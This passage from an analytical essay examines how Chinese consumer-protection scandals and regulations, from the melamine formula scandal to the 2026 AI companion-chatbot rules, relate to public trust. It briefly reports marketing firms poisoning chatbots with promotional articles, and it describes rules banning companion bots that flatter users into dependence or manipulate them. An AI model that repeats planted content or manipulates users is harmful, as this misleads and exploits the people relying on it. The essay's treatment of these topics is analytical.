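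Official action follows quickly. *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches* (Zhang, 2026) reports that after the 2026 broadcast, the market regulator said it had activated its emergency response and sent out enforcement teams. For an item on AI that year, reporters invented a product as part of their investigation and showed that marketing firms were flooding the internet with promotional articles so that chatbots would repeat them (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*). Viewers therefore saw state television expose the abuse and heard almost at once that regulators were dealing with it.

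The choice of targets makes the programme a poor guide to who is at fault. *Consumer rights need further work* (Li, 2014) repeats an allegation, supported by some of the production staff, that companies buy more advertising on CCTV before the broadcast to avoid being targeted. China Digital Times, a site that archives censored Chinese material, describes a leaked 2018 directive that encouraged news outlets to celebrate the programme's successes, particularly against foreign companies. It also quotes a Chinese commentator who called the day a drop in the ocean of safety scandals. The broadcast can still build trust, since people can respond to a selective picture as readily as to a fair one, but some of that trust may come from publicity more than from protection.

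### From harm to trust in four steps

A 2004 scandal in Fuyang, a city in Anhui province, shows how the process is supposed to work. Traders there sold infant formula with so little nourishment that babies wasted away while their heads looked swollen. At least twelve died. Tam and Yang (2005) record in *Food Safety and the Development of Regulatory Institutions in China* that a hospital admitted the first of these babies in January 2003. The local market regulator, they write, received complaints from May but did nothing until late December, after journalists had begun to report the sales. CCTV reported the story nationally on 19 April 2004, and Premier Wen Jiabao sent an investigation team the next day. National inspectors then checked 496 producers, stopped production at 54 of them and passed 30 cases to the police.

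The claimed mechanism follows the same sequence: a product harms people, the public learns of it, the central government punishes the firms and the local officials who failed to stop them, and people credit the central government. Each step depends on conditions that might not hold.

Harm helps the state only if people blame the seller or the local authorities for it. Tam and Yang count six national bodies that shared responsibility for food safety, and the overlap let each blame another. An official at Fuyang's quality inspectorate blamed the inspectorate's long inaction on the commerce bureau's failure to hand over the case. When a soy milk drink made more than 3,000 schoolchildren ill in the north-eastern city of Haicheng in 2003, about 1,000 parents blocked a railway to protest against the local government's response. Such anger fits the explanation as long as it is directed only at local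 authorities.

Exposing dangerous products builds trust in the state only if people see the state as their ally. If a foreign newspaper or an independent campaigner reveals the danger, the credit may go to them instead. In China the state often exposed the dangers itself. *Weekly Quality Report*, a programme on the state broadcaster CCTV, investigated fake and unsafe products. The national quality inspectorate co-sponsored the programme, which began in 2003 and soon became one of the channel's most-watched.

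Punishment must convince people that the government is both able and willing to act. The political scientist Lily Tsai makes the fullest argument for this step in *When People Want Punishment*. Her experiments in two rural regions of China and an online survey of city residents found that people prefer leaders who punish wrongdoing inside the government, even if those leaders fail in other ways. *What makes anticorruption popular?* (Tsai, Trinh and Liu, 2021) examined why, using conjoint experiments with invented officials. It found evidence that punishing corruption signals that an official can get things done and shares the public's morals.

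The centre gains credit for punishing officials only if people see it as separate from them. MIT News' *Punishment for the people* reports Tsai's argument that Beijing gives local officials so many tasks without the money to carry them out that they can hardly avoid breaking rules, so the centre can always present them as the culprits and itself as the one that brings them to justice. According to *When People Want Punishment*, Chinese authorities have at times even encouraged outrage at local agents to benefit from punishing them. Beliefs about rights may also help the centre gain credit. In a 1993 survey that Hooper cites, four times as many people thought the right to security of life came from the state as thought people were born with it. Someone who believes this would see compensation for a counterfeit product as something the government provided.

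Tsai's experiments are good evidence that punishment wins approval, but they do not test the whole sequence. They concern corruption, not dangerous products, and the officials in the conjoint experiments were local, so the result does not show that Beijing gets credit. Approving of an official for a past punishment is also not the same as trusting how the regulator will act in future.

### The melamine scandal

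Four years after Fuyang, a much larger disaster was a harder test of the explanation. It involved melamine, a cheap industrial chemical used in plastics and resins. *The Melamine Incident*, written by Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues (2009) for the World Health Organization (WHO), explains that people who had watered down raw milk added melamine to hide the dilution. They did this at the stations that collected milk from farmers.

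The trick worked because the usual protein tests measure nitrogen, which protein contains, and multiply the result by a fixed factor, about 6.4 for milk. Nitrogen makes up 67% of melamine by mass, according to IRGC (2018), a foundation that studies risk, so a gram of melamine registers as about 4.3 grams of protein. If a seller adds 250 grams of water to a kilogram of milk containing 30 grams of protein, the protein content falls from 3% to 2.4%. To bring the reading back to 3%, the test must register another 7.5 grams of protein, which takes less than 2 grams of melamine.

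Melamine formed stones in infants' kidneys and urinary tracts, and some babies' kidneys failed. Sanlu, a dairy company in Hebei province, sold the worst-affected formula. WHO experts estimated that babies who drank it took in 40 to 120 times the tolerable daily amount of melamine.

On 12 September 2008 the government reported 432 cases and one death. By the end of the month the official count was more than 53,000 sick babies and four deaths, according to Zhao and Lim (2008), and by 1 December the Ministry of Health had confirmed 294,000 cases and six deaths. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, says the last jump occurred because earlier counts included only children treated in hospital. Most of the affected children had no symptoms, but more than 50,000 went into hospital. Inspectors found melamine in formula from 22 manufacturers, including Mengniu and Yili, two of the country's biggest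 dairies.

Sanlu and local officials had known about the melamine for some time. Gossner and colleagues report the dates that Chinese authorities gave the WHO. Parents complained to Sanlu from December 2007, and the first child died on 1 May 2008. Sanlu detected melamine in June but told the local government only in August, while Beijing was hosting the Olympic Games. The provincial government did not hear until 9 September. Scientific American's *Again with the melamine?* reported suspicions at the time that the government had covered up the scandal to avoid bad publicity during the Games.

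The public learned of the Sanlu scandal partly through people whom Beijing did not direct. Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy company that owned 43% of Sanlu, had pressed for a public recall without success, and New Zealand's government raised the matter with Beijing on 8 September. The next day, Shanghai Daily reported that 14 infants in Gansu province had kidney stones after drinking one brand of formula. Jian Guangzhou, a reporter at another Shanghai paper, named Sanlu on 11 September. The state broadcaster had brought the Fuyang scandal to national attention, but this time the central government was responding to a story that was already becoming public.

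### Punishments and new food laws

The punishments were severe and very public. Sanlu went bankrupt, and in January 2009 a court sentenced its chairwoman, Tian Wenhua, to life in prison. In November the state executed two men, one for making and selling melamine powder and the other for selling adulterated milk. The Party secretary and the mayor of Shijiazhuang, Sanlu's home city, lost their posts. Li Changjiang, the head of the national quality inspectorate, resigned but later received another official post.

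The Food Safety Law of 2009 replaced a weaker food hygiene law. It let buyers of unsafe food claim ten times the price, banned exemptions from food inspection and created a national commission to coordinate the agencies that had blamed one another in Fuyang. According to Zhou, the 2015 revision tightened oversight of production and sales, raised fines, allowed businesses to be closed for serious offences and required suppliers to keep full records. Makers of infant formula also had to register their recipes with the national regulator.

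Enforcement of these laws has been uneven. Zhou finds that local protectionism often shields businesses and that regulators hesitate to confront influential firms. In an interview in Asterisk's *China’s Policy Failures*, John Yasuda, a political scientist who wrote a book on China's food regulation, blames poor coordination between central and local governments. The Paulson Institute's *How China Can Fix Its Food Safety System* cites his finding that food complaints to the consumers association rose by 22% from 2010 to 2011, after the new law. That could mean that food was getting worse or that more people thought complaining was worthwhile. In 2025 prosecutors charged 9,595 people in 5,026 criminal cases over food, according to China Daily's *Authorities intensify crackdown on counterfeit goods* (2026). Those numbers could likewise reflect active enforcement or continuing problems with food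 safety.

### Sanlu's exemption and the parents' campaign

The obvious objection is that the state helped cause the harm it punished. Officials had licensed Sanlu, one of the country's largest makers of infant formula, and the national quality inspectorate had exempted its products from routine inspection as a reward for a good record. This was the same central agency that had checked formula makers after Fuyang and co-sponsored the television programme on unsafe goods. Local officials did hold back Sanlu's report for weeks, but that does not fully explain the failure, because the central agency had itself chosen to stop routine inspections.

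Defenders can answer that trust does not require a perfect record. The government abolished the exemptions within days of the scandal, the head of the inspectorate resigned, and the 2009 law made the change permanent. Tsai's finding that punishment wins approval even for leaders who fail in other ways supports this answer. But the answer weakens the claim that protection earned trust, because it makes approval depend on punishment after the harm is done. A parent may approve of the execution of the man who sold the poison and still doubt that the next tin of milk powder is safe.

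Severe punishment after the 2008 Sanlu baby formula scandal did not quickly restore trust in the regulator. Many parents were already looking for imported brands that September, according to IBFAN's *The Sanlu Fiasco* (2008), a statement from a network that campaigns against the marketing of baby formula, and the demand lasted for years. In March 2013, well after the new food law, Hong Kong limited travellers to two tins each because shoppers from the mainland were emptying its shelves. Feihe, a Chinese brand, overtook its foreign rivals only around 2020. Distrust of Chinese dairies alone does not explain this, because parents who were confident that the regulator would catch a bad dairy would have had little reason to pay more for a foreign brand.

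The treatment of the victims' families is even harder to reconcile with the explanation. The dairy companies funded a compensation plan that paid 2,000 yuan for an ordinary case, 30,000 for a serious one and 200,000 for a death. Zhao Lianhai, whose son had fallen ill, set up a website for parents who wanted more and helped them organise. Police detained him in November 2009, the same month as the executions. A year later a Beijing court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison on a public-order charge, though the authorities soon released him on medical parole.

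Zhao had done much of what the state encouraged consumers to do. He informed other buyers, complained about a company and asked for compensation. But his campaign was independent of the consumers association, and it also drew attention to how officials had handled the scandal. Suppressing it may have helped the central government keep the credit, since people who heard about the executions but not about Zhao would have seen only a state punishing those who had harmed children. To the extent that this happened, the trust came from censorship as well as from state protection.

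## The case extended to platforms, personal data and AI

The claim that protection earned trust is harder to support for technology than for food. Parents could see that a baby was ill, but people whose apps overcharge them or copy their contacts may never find out. In several well-known episodes the public learned of a harm and officials acted on it, but it is often harder to show that users were better off afterwards.

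### Wei Zexi and paid search results

Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old student with a rare soft-tissue cancer, died in April 2016. He had found his last treatment through a paid listing on Baidu, China's main search engine. The treatment was an unproven immunotherapy at a paramilitary police hospital in Beijing. Baidu sold prominent positions to advertisers, and many users could not tell the paid listings from ordinary results. Wei had described his experience online, and his account spread widely after he died.

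Within weeks, investigators from several agencies ordered Baidu to stop ranking paid results by price alone, mark them clearly and keep them below 30% of a page. Rules issued later that year classed paid search results as advertising, which must carry a label, so patients searching for a hospital could now see which ones had paid to appear.

The episode fits the explanation only loosely. The patient exposed the harm himself, and the hospital belonged to a state body. The main remedy was a label, which someone with the market-focused view could also support because it helps people choose for themselves.

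### Prices and delivery times set by software

Shoppers complained that apps charged loyal customers more, a practice known in Chinese as *sha shu*, or exploiting returning customers. Software estimates from people's habits how much they will pay and sets the price accordingly. A frequent traveller might see a room at 500 yuan that the same app offers a newcomer at 400. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid unreasonable price differences based on customers' preferences and buying habits, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's guide to Chinese AI rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Chen and Xu describe this ban as a response to widespread public discontent. But customers find it hard to use because they normally see only their own price, and the word "unreasonable" may allow introductory discounts.

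In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that delivery platforms' software kept cutting the time allowed for each order, so riders sped and ran red lights to avoid penalties. According to a University of Essex overview of Chinese AI governance, the article set off China's most heated discussion yet of manipulation by algorithm. In July 2021 the labour ministry and seven other departments called on platforms to consult unions or workers' representatives about algorithms that affect workers' interests. SAMR and other agencies then told food-delivery platforms to publish the rules of these algorithms in advance.

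It is doubtful that this helped much. Drivers for the haulage app Huolala later held a nationwide strike over a new ordering system that they said lowered their pay. China Labour Bulletin, a labour rights group quoted by the University of Essex, called the regulatory process "at most a slap on the wrist". China's only legal trade union federation is loyal to the Party and has failed to organise platform workers. The new guidance might have improved the government's standing with customers who read about it, but riders had more reason to judge the government by their pay.

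### Face recognition and personal data

In 2019 Guo Bing, a law professor, sued Hangzhou Safari Park for requiring visitors to scan their faces to enter. He said he was acting for many other people as well as himself. The court awarded him about 1,000 yuan and ordered the park to delete his facial data, but it did not rule against face scans in general. In 2021 the Supreme People's Court told lower courts to treat unlawful face recognition in places such as hotels and shopping centres as a violation of personal rights.

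Users also won limited victories against large platforms. A user named Huang sued Tencent because its reading app had linked her account to her contacts on the messaging service WeChat and shown them her virtual bookshelf. In 2020 the Beijing Internet Court found that Tencent had infringed her rights over her personal information but had not violated her privacy, and it awarded her a small sum. The court ruled the same way in a case against Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

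The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gave everyone broader rights. People can ask a company what data it holds on them, obtain a copy, correct mistakes and have the data deleted when they stop using a service. They can also turn off targeting based on personal characteristics. A company needs separate consent to pass data to another firm or to process sensitive information. The law defines sensitive information more widely than EU law does, and includes financial records and location. A company cannot refuse service to people who withhold consent unless the service needs the data. For example, a torch app cannot require users to share their location.

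This law is the measure in this history that most closely matches the Ipsos question on whether firms using AI will protect personal data. It could help explain why 73% of Chinese respondents said yes. But showing that it raised trust would require comparable answers from before November 2021 and evidence that respondents knew about the law.

### The platform campaign against Ant, Alibaba and Didi

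The platform campaign began with finance. On 2 November 2020, four regulators proposed that online lenders fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. The next day the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments and lending company that grew out of the online retailer Alibaba. Draft antitrust guidelines for platforms followed about a week later, and the campaign spread to online shopping, ride-hailing and private tutoring.

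The complaint against Ant was that it could lend state banks' money to consumers and encourage them to borrow heavily, while bearing little of the loss itself. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese technology regulation, told The Wire China in 2024 that the central bank had learned from scandals at other private financial groups. She argues that regulators had legitimate reasons in each case and that the campaign was not simply an assault on private business.

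Alibaba pressed merchants to sell only on its own sites. Rivals such as JD.com had complained, but regulators were lenient while the leadership favoured growth. In 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for this, one of the campaign's record-breaking penalties, according to Singer and Sheehan. Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York that summer against regulators' advice. The CAC opened a cybersecurity review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In 2022 it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for illegally collecting passengers' data and other breaches.

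The penalties were visible, but the gains for users are less clear. When The Wire China asked whether consumers were better off, Zhang replied that competition had hardly changed. Alibaba and Didi had lost a little market share, no significant new competitors had appeared, and the new data rules burdened small firms most. Investors were also alarmed. Her answer was mainly about competition, so it leaves open whether the campaign made companies more careful with people's data.

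Zhang traces both the leniency and the severity to the way Chinese officials answer to their superiors. While the leadership supported platforms, agencies held back to avoid contradicting it. Once it signalled a campaign, they competed to show loyalty and enlarge their own powers, with few checks on them. If she is right, someone who trusts the regulator is relying largely on the leadership's current priorities, because the same agency could ignore a complaint one year and punish the company severely the next.

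### Limits on children's gaming

China began building "anti-addiction" controls for online games in 2005. In 2019 the state limited under-18s to 90 minutes of play on most days, and in 2021 it cut this to one hour a day, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Companies use national identity numbers to check players' ages. Also in 2021, the short-video app Douyin limited verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day of selected content, such as science experiments, and shut them out between 10 pm and 6 am.

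Chen and Xu cite research that identifies parents' demand for stricter rules as one reason for the 2021 limits. They also report support for Douyin's restrictions among parents who could not control what their children did online.

In the only large test of the gaming limits, Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of playtime in China and found no credible evidence that the 2019 limits had reduced heavy play. Their data came from one segment of the industry and did not identify players' ages, so adults' play could have masked a fall among children. They also did not test the stricter 2021 limits. Still, the result is plausible because children can get round the controls with an adult's identity number. Parents may have trusted the state more for taking their side by imposing limits, whether or not the limits worked.

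### What the AI rules give an ordinary user

China has regulated AI through a series of separate measures. The table shows the parts that matter most to someone using an app.

| Rules | In force since | What a user gets | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | A switch to turn off personalised recommendations, and a basic explanation of how they work | Many other duties are too vague to enforce |
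| Deepfakes | January 2023 | Labels, a way to complain, and a duty to obtain people's consent before editing their face or voice | The same rules require firms to suppress "rumours" |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | A way to complain, and limits on how providers keep and share what users type | They do not cover systems closed to the public |
| Labelling of AI content | September 2025 | A visible mark on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file | A mark helps only if people notice it and nobody removes it |
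| Companion chatbots | July 2026 | Reminders, an easy way to leave, control over chat records, and protection for minors | The highest fine is 200,000 yuan |

The clearest practical result is the switch that lets users turn off recommendations. Singer and Sheehan report that the 2022 rules pushed platforms to add it, but consider provisions such as the duty to "actively transmit positive energy" unenforceable. "Positive energy" is a favourite phrase of Xi's and, according to Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn*, a euphemism for censorship. The same rules that led to the off switch therefore also govern which opinions an app may promote.

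The deepfake rules also combine protection and control. If an app lets someone put a colleague's face in a video, its provider must prompt the user to tell the colleague and get their consent. Asia Society considers this a protection that almost anyone would welcome. The provider must also remove false information and report it to the authorities, who treat some accurate accounts of past events as rumours. The labelling rules have since become more detailed. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists GB 45438-2025 as a mandatory national standard for labelling.

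Regulators weakened the generative AI measures before issuing them. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required providers to guarantee that their systems' output was true and accurate, which no developer could do. Providers would also have had three months to retrain any model that produced illegal content. After scholars and companies objected, the final version called only for appropriate measures on accuracy and dropped the deadline. Users also lost some protection when regulators removed a ban on profiling them. Regulators also narrowed a duty to prevent addiction from all users to minors, as Chen and Xu point out.

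### The 2026 rules on companion chatbots

By 2025 many people in China were using chatbots as friends, partners or substitutes for dead relatives. A survey of more than 8,500 minors that year found that over 20% wanted to chat only with AI, not real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Earlier enforcement had focused on sexual content. The developer MiniMax withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores in 2023 because of pornographic material. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the makers of another app, Zhumengdao, over content that harmed minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*.

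The CAC and four other bodies issued rules for AI companions in April 2026 that treat users' dependence as a harm. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets them out article by article. Providers may not flatter users to the point of dependence, manipulate them into decisions against their own interests or design a service to replace real relationships. They may not offer a virtual partner or relative to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other companion services. Parents can see summaries of a child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

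Adults can also copy or delete their chat history, and a provider needs separate consent to train a model on sensitive information from it. When a user asks to leave, the chatbot must end the conversation and not press them to stay. If a user appears suicidal, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

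When China's AI companion rules took effect on 15 July, Doubao and Qwen, with roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users, shut down the characters that users had created. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so in June. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, and others were angry at losing a companion they had come to see as a lover. Some parents were relieved. Doubao's users had until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, a companion app from the same company, before Doubao deleted it.

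A strict rule can weaken in practice, as it has with the app Maoxiang. Its July 2026 privacy policy said only that the app "may" require age verification. A child who turns on the mode for minors finds four characters: three teachers and a homework helper. But a child can avoid this mode by registering with an adult's details. Sixth Tone reports that several other apps began to require identity checks as users arrived from Doubao and Qwen.

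The fines are too small to explain why the big companies moved so fast. Even when a breach endangers life or health and causes harm, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000. But regulators can also suspend a service, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, losing access to the market is a far greater threat than the fine.

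Chinese scholars disagree about how well China's rules work. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, contrasts them with laws in New York and California, which let adults decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. According to 辛, China recognises that users are vulnerable and protects them more actively. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find the definitions unclear and the categories of vulnerable people too crude, and would take users' mental state into account. The rules single out the old and the young, but a lonely 40-year-old may need more protection than a cheerful pensioner.

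The CAC has also proposed rules for "digital humans", the computer-generated people who appear in videos and livestreams. The draft would require prominent labels and ban creating digital humans from another person's data without consent, GDN Online reports.

### Protection for the public or support for industry

Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the generative AI measures and local AI laws offer the public little protection and mainly signal support for industry. She draws on a theory of the "expressive" power of law, which holds that a law can change behaviour by shaping people's expectations and helping them coordinate, even if nobody enforces it. On this reading, the softening of the 2023 draft signalled to investors that the officials who wanted growth had prevailed over those who wanted control, and to agencies and courts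 that they should treat AI firms leniently.

The text of the measures gives her view some support. The measures largely repeat duties from existing laws and leave hard questions, such as when training a model infringes copyright, to future courts or legislators. The first article of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) names the healthy development of generative AI as a purpose before it mentions citizens' rights. Early enforcement also fits her view. In her 2024 interview, Zhang said that regulators had approved 11 firms within two weeks of the measures taking effect and had investigated none for data violations.

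She also gives a reason to expect leniency. The Chinese state makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict rules would hurt its own interests. Lawmakers had been similarly lenient with online shopping, dropping most of the eight detailed data protection provisions in the first draft of the E-Commerce Law after intensive lobbying by technology firms.

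The companion rules are the best evidence against extending her critique to everything China has done since. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary on the draft describes it as a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance, well beyond the early focus on controlling content. The rules also led large companies to close a popular feature, the characters on Doubao and Qwen. Zhang had predicted that regulators were highly unlikely to act aggressively against the big AI firms, and these closures are hard to reconcile with a purely promotional policy. But the companies closed the characters without being fined, and their main assistants were unaffected. Her critique holds best for the 2023 measures, which also cover the chatbots most people use.

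This matters for trust because users can see an announcement more easily than they can judge enforcement. Someone who hears that China was first to regulate generative AI may feel protected without knowing what the CAC removed from the draft.

### State, firms and society as makers of the rules

Pressure from parents over gaming and from shoppers over pricing supports Chen and Xu's view that China's rules are not made by a single commanding state. Companies also take part. Tencent and the video platform Kuaishou helped draft a standard on AI-based apps for minors, alongside universities and a federation of internet organisations.

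Companies sometimes punish people more harshly than the law does. In February 2024 a video blogger with millions of followers claimed to have found a Chinese pupil's lost homework in a Paris restaurant. Journalists and internet users could not trace the pupil, and the blogger admitted that she had staged the story. The police imposed an administrative penalty, but the major platforms permanently banned her accounts, which had earned an estimated 20 million yuan or more a year. Chen and Xu attribute the severity of the bans partly to advertisers, who do not want to be associated with a liar.

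Their account makes it more plausible that some Chinese trust is a response to what the state does for people, since a government that takes up parents' complaints gives them a reason to expect help again. But they studied documents, not public attitudes, and their examples, such as children's gaming and a hoax about homework, come from areas where public demand and Party control seldom conflict. They acknowledge that politically sensitive fields need separate study.

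Zhang's evidence also shows a state open to outside influence, but the influence comes from companies that wanted weaker rules. The two accounts are compatible, since the same government can limit gaming in response to parents and let technology firms remove data protection from a law. People's opinion of the regulator may depend on which of these they hear about, and lobbying over a draft law attracts far less attention than a new limit on children's screen time.

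### State surveillance and the state's own explanation

Most of these protections restrain companies but do little to limit the state's own surveillance. Asia Society notes that the algorithm rules forbid firms to manipulate users with fake accounts, while the government floods platforms with automated posts to bury news of protests. The authorities use face recognition to track and repress Uyghurs in Xinjiang on a large scale. Officials have also misused public health data, including data from the pandemic's health codes. A person can trust the state to control Tencent and still have little defence against state surveillance.

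Chinese state media nevertheless present the law as a reason for the public's confidence. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cites a survey in which 69% of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. It suggests that "stronger legal safeguards" may be part of the reason, along with practical benefits in daily life and a society used to rapid change. Xinhua is the state's official news agency, so this is the state's account of its own success, and it offers no evidence that the safeguards affected the survey answers. The other two factors would explain optimism about AI even if people had never heard of the rules.

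## The market-focused view: competition, choice and the benefits of growth

People who hold the market-focused view would accept Xinhua's point about practical benefits but give the law much less credit. They would say that people in China like technology because it made daily life easier while incomes were rising, and that the state helped mainly by letting this happen.

### Why its holders distrust intervention

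The market-focused view relies on courts to enforce contracts and make firms pay for harm. Liu and Weingast (2018), in *Taobao, Federalism, and the Emergence of Law, Chinese Style*, quote Adam Smith's remark that prosperity requires little more than "peace, easy taxes, and a tolerable administration of justice". Beyond that, the view holds that firms behave well because behaving badly loses them money, so officials do not have to set product standards in advance. A phone maker whose batteries fail loses buyers to its rivals, bad reviews deter new customers, and lawsuits add damages to the lost sales.

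Officials who decide in advance may get it wrong, and they seldom see the harm, because nobody complains about lacking a product that was never invented. Rules can also favour large firms. If compliance costs every company 2 million yuan a year, a large one can easily afford it, but a start-up with ten employees may close.

Large firms can also influence the rules. Zhang told The Wire China that Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, has submitted more than 50 proposals to China's legislature. The government's 2015 "Internet Plus" plan, which began the best years for consumer technology firms, was originally Ma's idea. Many platforms also had investors from powerful political families, who could protect them from trouble.

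In the 1980s, Beijing let provinces run much of their own economic policy and keep most of any extra tax revenue, so they competed to attract business. Guangdong freed grain prices in 1992, and other provinces copied it when the experiment worked. Liu and Weingast argue that this delegation supported China's growth in the absence of strong courts. Someone who prospered in those years might think well of new technology, and of the government that allowed it to develop, even if they never noticed regulators at work.

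Unlike Chinese enforcement, growth could also explain why people in India and Indonesia are so positive about AI. But Singapore and South Korea are already rich, and people there are still much more positive than Americans.

### How Alipay made strangers willing to trade

The best Chinese evidence for the market-focused view comes from e-commerce. In *The Political Economy of E-Commerce in China*, Liu (2025) asks why anyone trusted online shopping when fakes were everywhere and the legal system was weak. Fewer than 10% of people used credit cards, so most shoppers had no card company to help them dispute a bad purchase. In *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu*, Liu explains that trades stalled over whether the buyer should pay first or the seller should ship first. Buyers feared that sellers would take their money and send nothing, and sellers feared that buyers would take the goods and not pay.

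Alibaba solved this on Taobao, its online marketplace, with a payment service called Alipay. It provided escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part:

1. The buyer pays Alipay, which keeps the money out of the seller's reach.
2. The seller sends the goods, knowing that the buyer has paid.
3. The buyer inspects the goods and confirms that they are satisfactory.
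4. Alipay releases the money to the seller. If either side complains before then, Alipay freezes the money during the investigation.

PayPal, the closest American equivalent, paid the merchant as soon as the buyer placed an order, according to O'Reilly's *The Chinese e-Merging Market, 2nd Edition*.

Escrow changes a seller's incentives. Suppose a seller paid 70 yuan for a jacket and offers it for 100. If the buyer pays her directly, she earns 30 yuan by sending the jacket and 100 by sending nothing. Under escrow, she earns nothing if she sends nothing, so she does better by sending the jacket. She could still send a shoddy copy that cost her 10 yuan and hope to earn 90. But if the buyer refuses to confirm the purchase and returns the copy, she gets no money and loses the postage.

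Ratings help when the buyer discovers the fraud too late, because later shoppers can see the seller's record before they pay. Selling the copy earns her 60 yuan more than selling the real jacket, which equals the profit on two honest sales. If a bad rating drives away three future customers, she loses more than she gained by cheating. The threat of a bad rating works best on sellers who plan to stay in business.

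Taobao also let buyers and sellers take disputes to an online jury of ordinary users, who voted on the outcome. By 2016 the platform had more than 10 million active sellers and 423 million active buyers. Liu and Weingast describe Taobao as privately supplying the law that online trade needed and the state had not provided.

Escrow protects buyers only against faults they can see before they confirm. A parent who bought Sanlu formula online in 2008 would have found the tin intact and released the money. Users also cannot inspect what an app does with their contacts. Even for ordinary goods the success was incomplete, since Liu says knock-offs arguably remain common.

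The state played a larger part in this than the market-focused view suggests. When Alipay began, only state-owned banks were allowed to offer payment services, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, told his staff that if anyone had to go to jail, he would. The government legalised non-bank payment services eight years later. Liu calls this "strategic non-regulation", because officials could have intervened but chose not to. In one village she visited, farmers had built illegal extensions to store goods for online sale. Officials left these standing but demolished similar ones in surrounding villages. A merchant told her that "no regulation is the best support", but that support depended on officials' favour.

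Alipay helps explain why so many Chinese respondents trust firms with their data. This is a problem for the protection account, because years of safe purchases would give people more reason to trust a technology company than a regulator.

### The platform campaign as investors and users saw it

Investors tend to describe the platform campaign as a costly mistake. Just before its cancelled listing, Ant had a valuation of $320 billion, more than JPMorgan, the biggest bank in the world. Liu says the 2021 measures reduced the market value of many technology companies and still affect the sector. Zhang told The Wire China that investment had plummeted and investors had become quick to panic. In December 2023, a draft rule on video games caused a severe market reaction that regulators had not expected, although lawyers had already seen earlier drafts. In this view, uncertainty caused the main damage,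 because a company can budget for a strict rule it knows about but not for a sudden change in what the leadership wants.

Users, workers and parents had other concerns. Before 2020, according to Liu, leaks of personal data were common and anyone could buy a stranger's details very cheaply. Shoppers complained about unfair prices, riders about delivery times and parents about gaming. To them, the campaign could look like the government was finally doing its job. Even within the industry, most people had expected a crackdown at some point.

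The investors' account leaves out where profits come from. A share price reflects expected profits, including any that come from overcharging. Suppose a platform charges loyal customers 5 yuan too much on a billion orders a year. An effective ban would reduce the company's annual profit by 5 billion yuan and lower its share price, but it would save customers the same amount.

Light regulation had not guaranteed competition either. By the end of 2020 one investment firm, Sequoia Capital China, owned stakes in more than 300 Chinese technology companies, including the rivals Alibaba, JD.com and Pinduoduo. Zhang says the firm seems to have helped arrange mergers between competitors, such as the food delivery platforms Meituan and Dianping.

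The users' account leaves out the products and jobs that the lost investment might have paid for. These losses are harder for parents to notice than a game locking their child out, because nobody can see a company that its founder decided not to start. The lack of evidence that the 2019 gaming limits reduced heavy play suggests that people can also easily mistake a penalty for a benefit. Still, public trust depends more on users than on investors because there are far more users.

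### Citizens in France, economic actors in Germany

The market-focused view is one of several Western traditions. Trumbull (2000), in *Contested Ideas of the Consumer*, compares France and Germany, which both began to build modern consumer protection in the 1970s. German policymakers treated the consumer as an economic actor equal to producers. They thought consumers fared badly when markets failed, often because buyers knew too little, so they focused on giving buyers better information. French policymakers treated the consumer as a citizen with a right to safety and moved the risk onto producers.

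*The Contested Consumer* (Trumbull, 2004) shows that the courts followed the same pattern. From 1968, a German company whose product hurt someone had to pay unless it could prove that it had not been negligent. From 1973, French courts treated the defect itself as proof of negligence, so a company was liable however careful it had been.

Trumbull does not think national culture explains the difference. France had a reputation for weak civic associations, yet its consumer groups attracted many members, organised boycotts and faced a divided industry. German industry was well organised, while German consumer groups had few members and depended on public money and seats on official committees. One German group, the Deutsches Verbraucherbund, recruited the public, partly by offering cheap flights to the United States. It had 50,000 members in 1970 but declined as the state gave more support to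 the official groups. China's consumer associations also depend on state money, but Germans were free to start independent ones.

Trumbull groups the United States with France, and Britain with Germany. Sweden had another system, in which an independent official negotiated with industry for consumers. Commentators usually call the United States market-driven, but Trumbull classifies liability differently. Holders of the market-focused view count liability as market discipline because no official has to approve the product, while Trumbull counts strict liability as protection because it moves risk from the buyer to the producer.

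The 2025 Ipsos figures on AI do not support a simple rule that more protection produces more trust. Trust in regulators was lower in France than in Germany and lower in the United States than in Britain. If the rule held, both results would be reversed. Four countries cannot settle the question, however, and EU law has since brought France and Germany closer together.

### What people in seven countries chose

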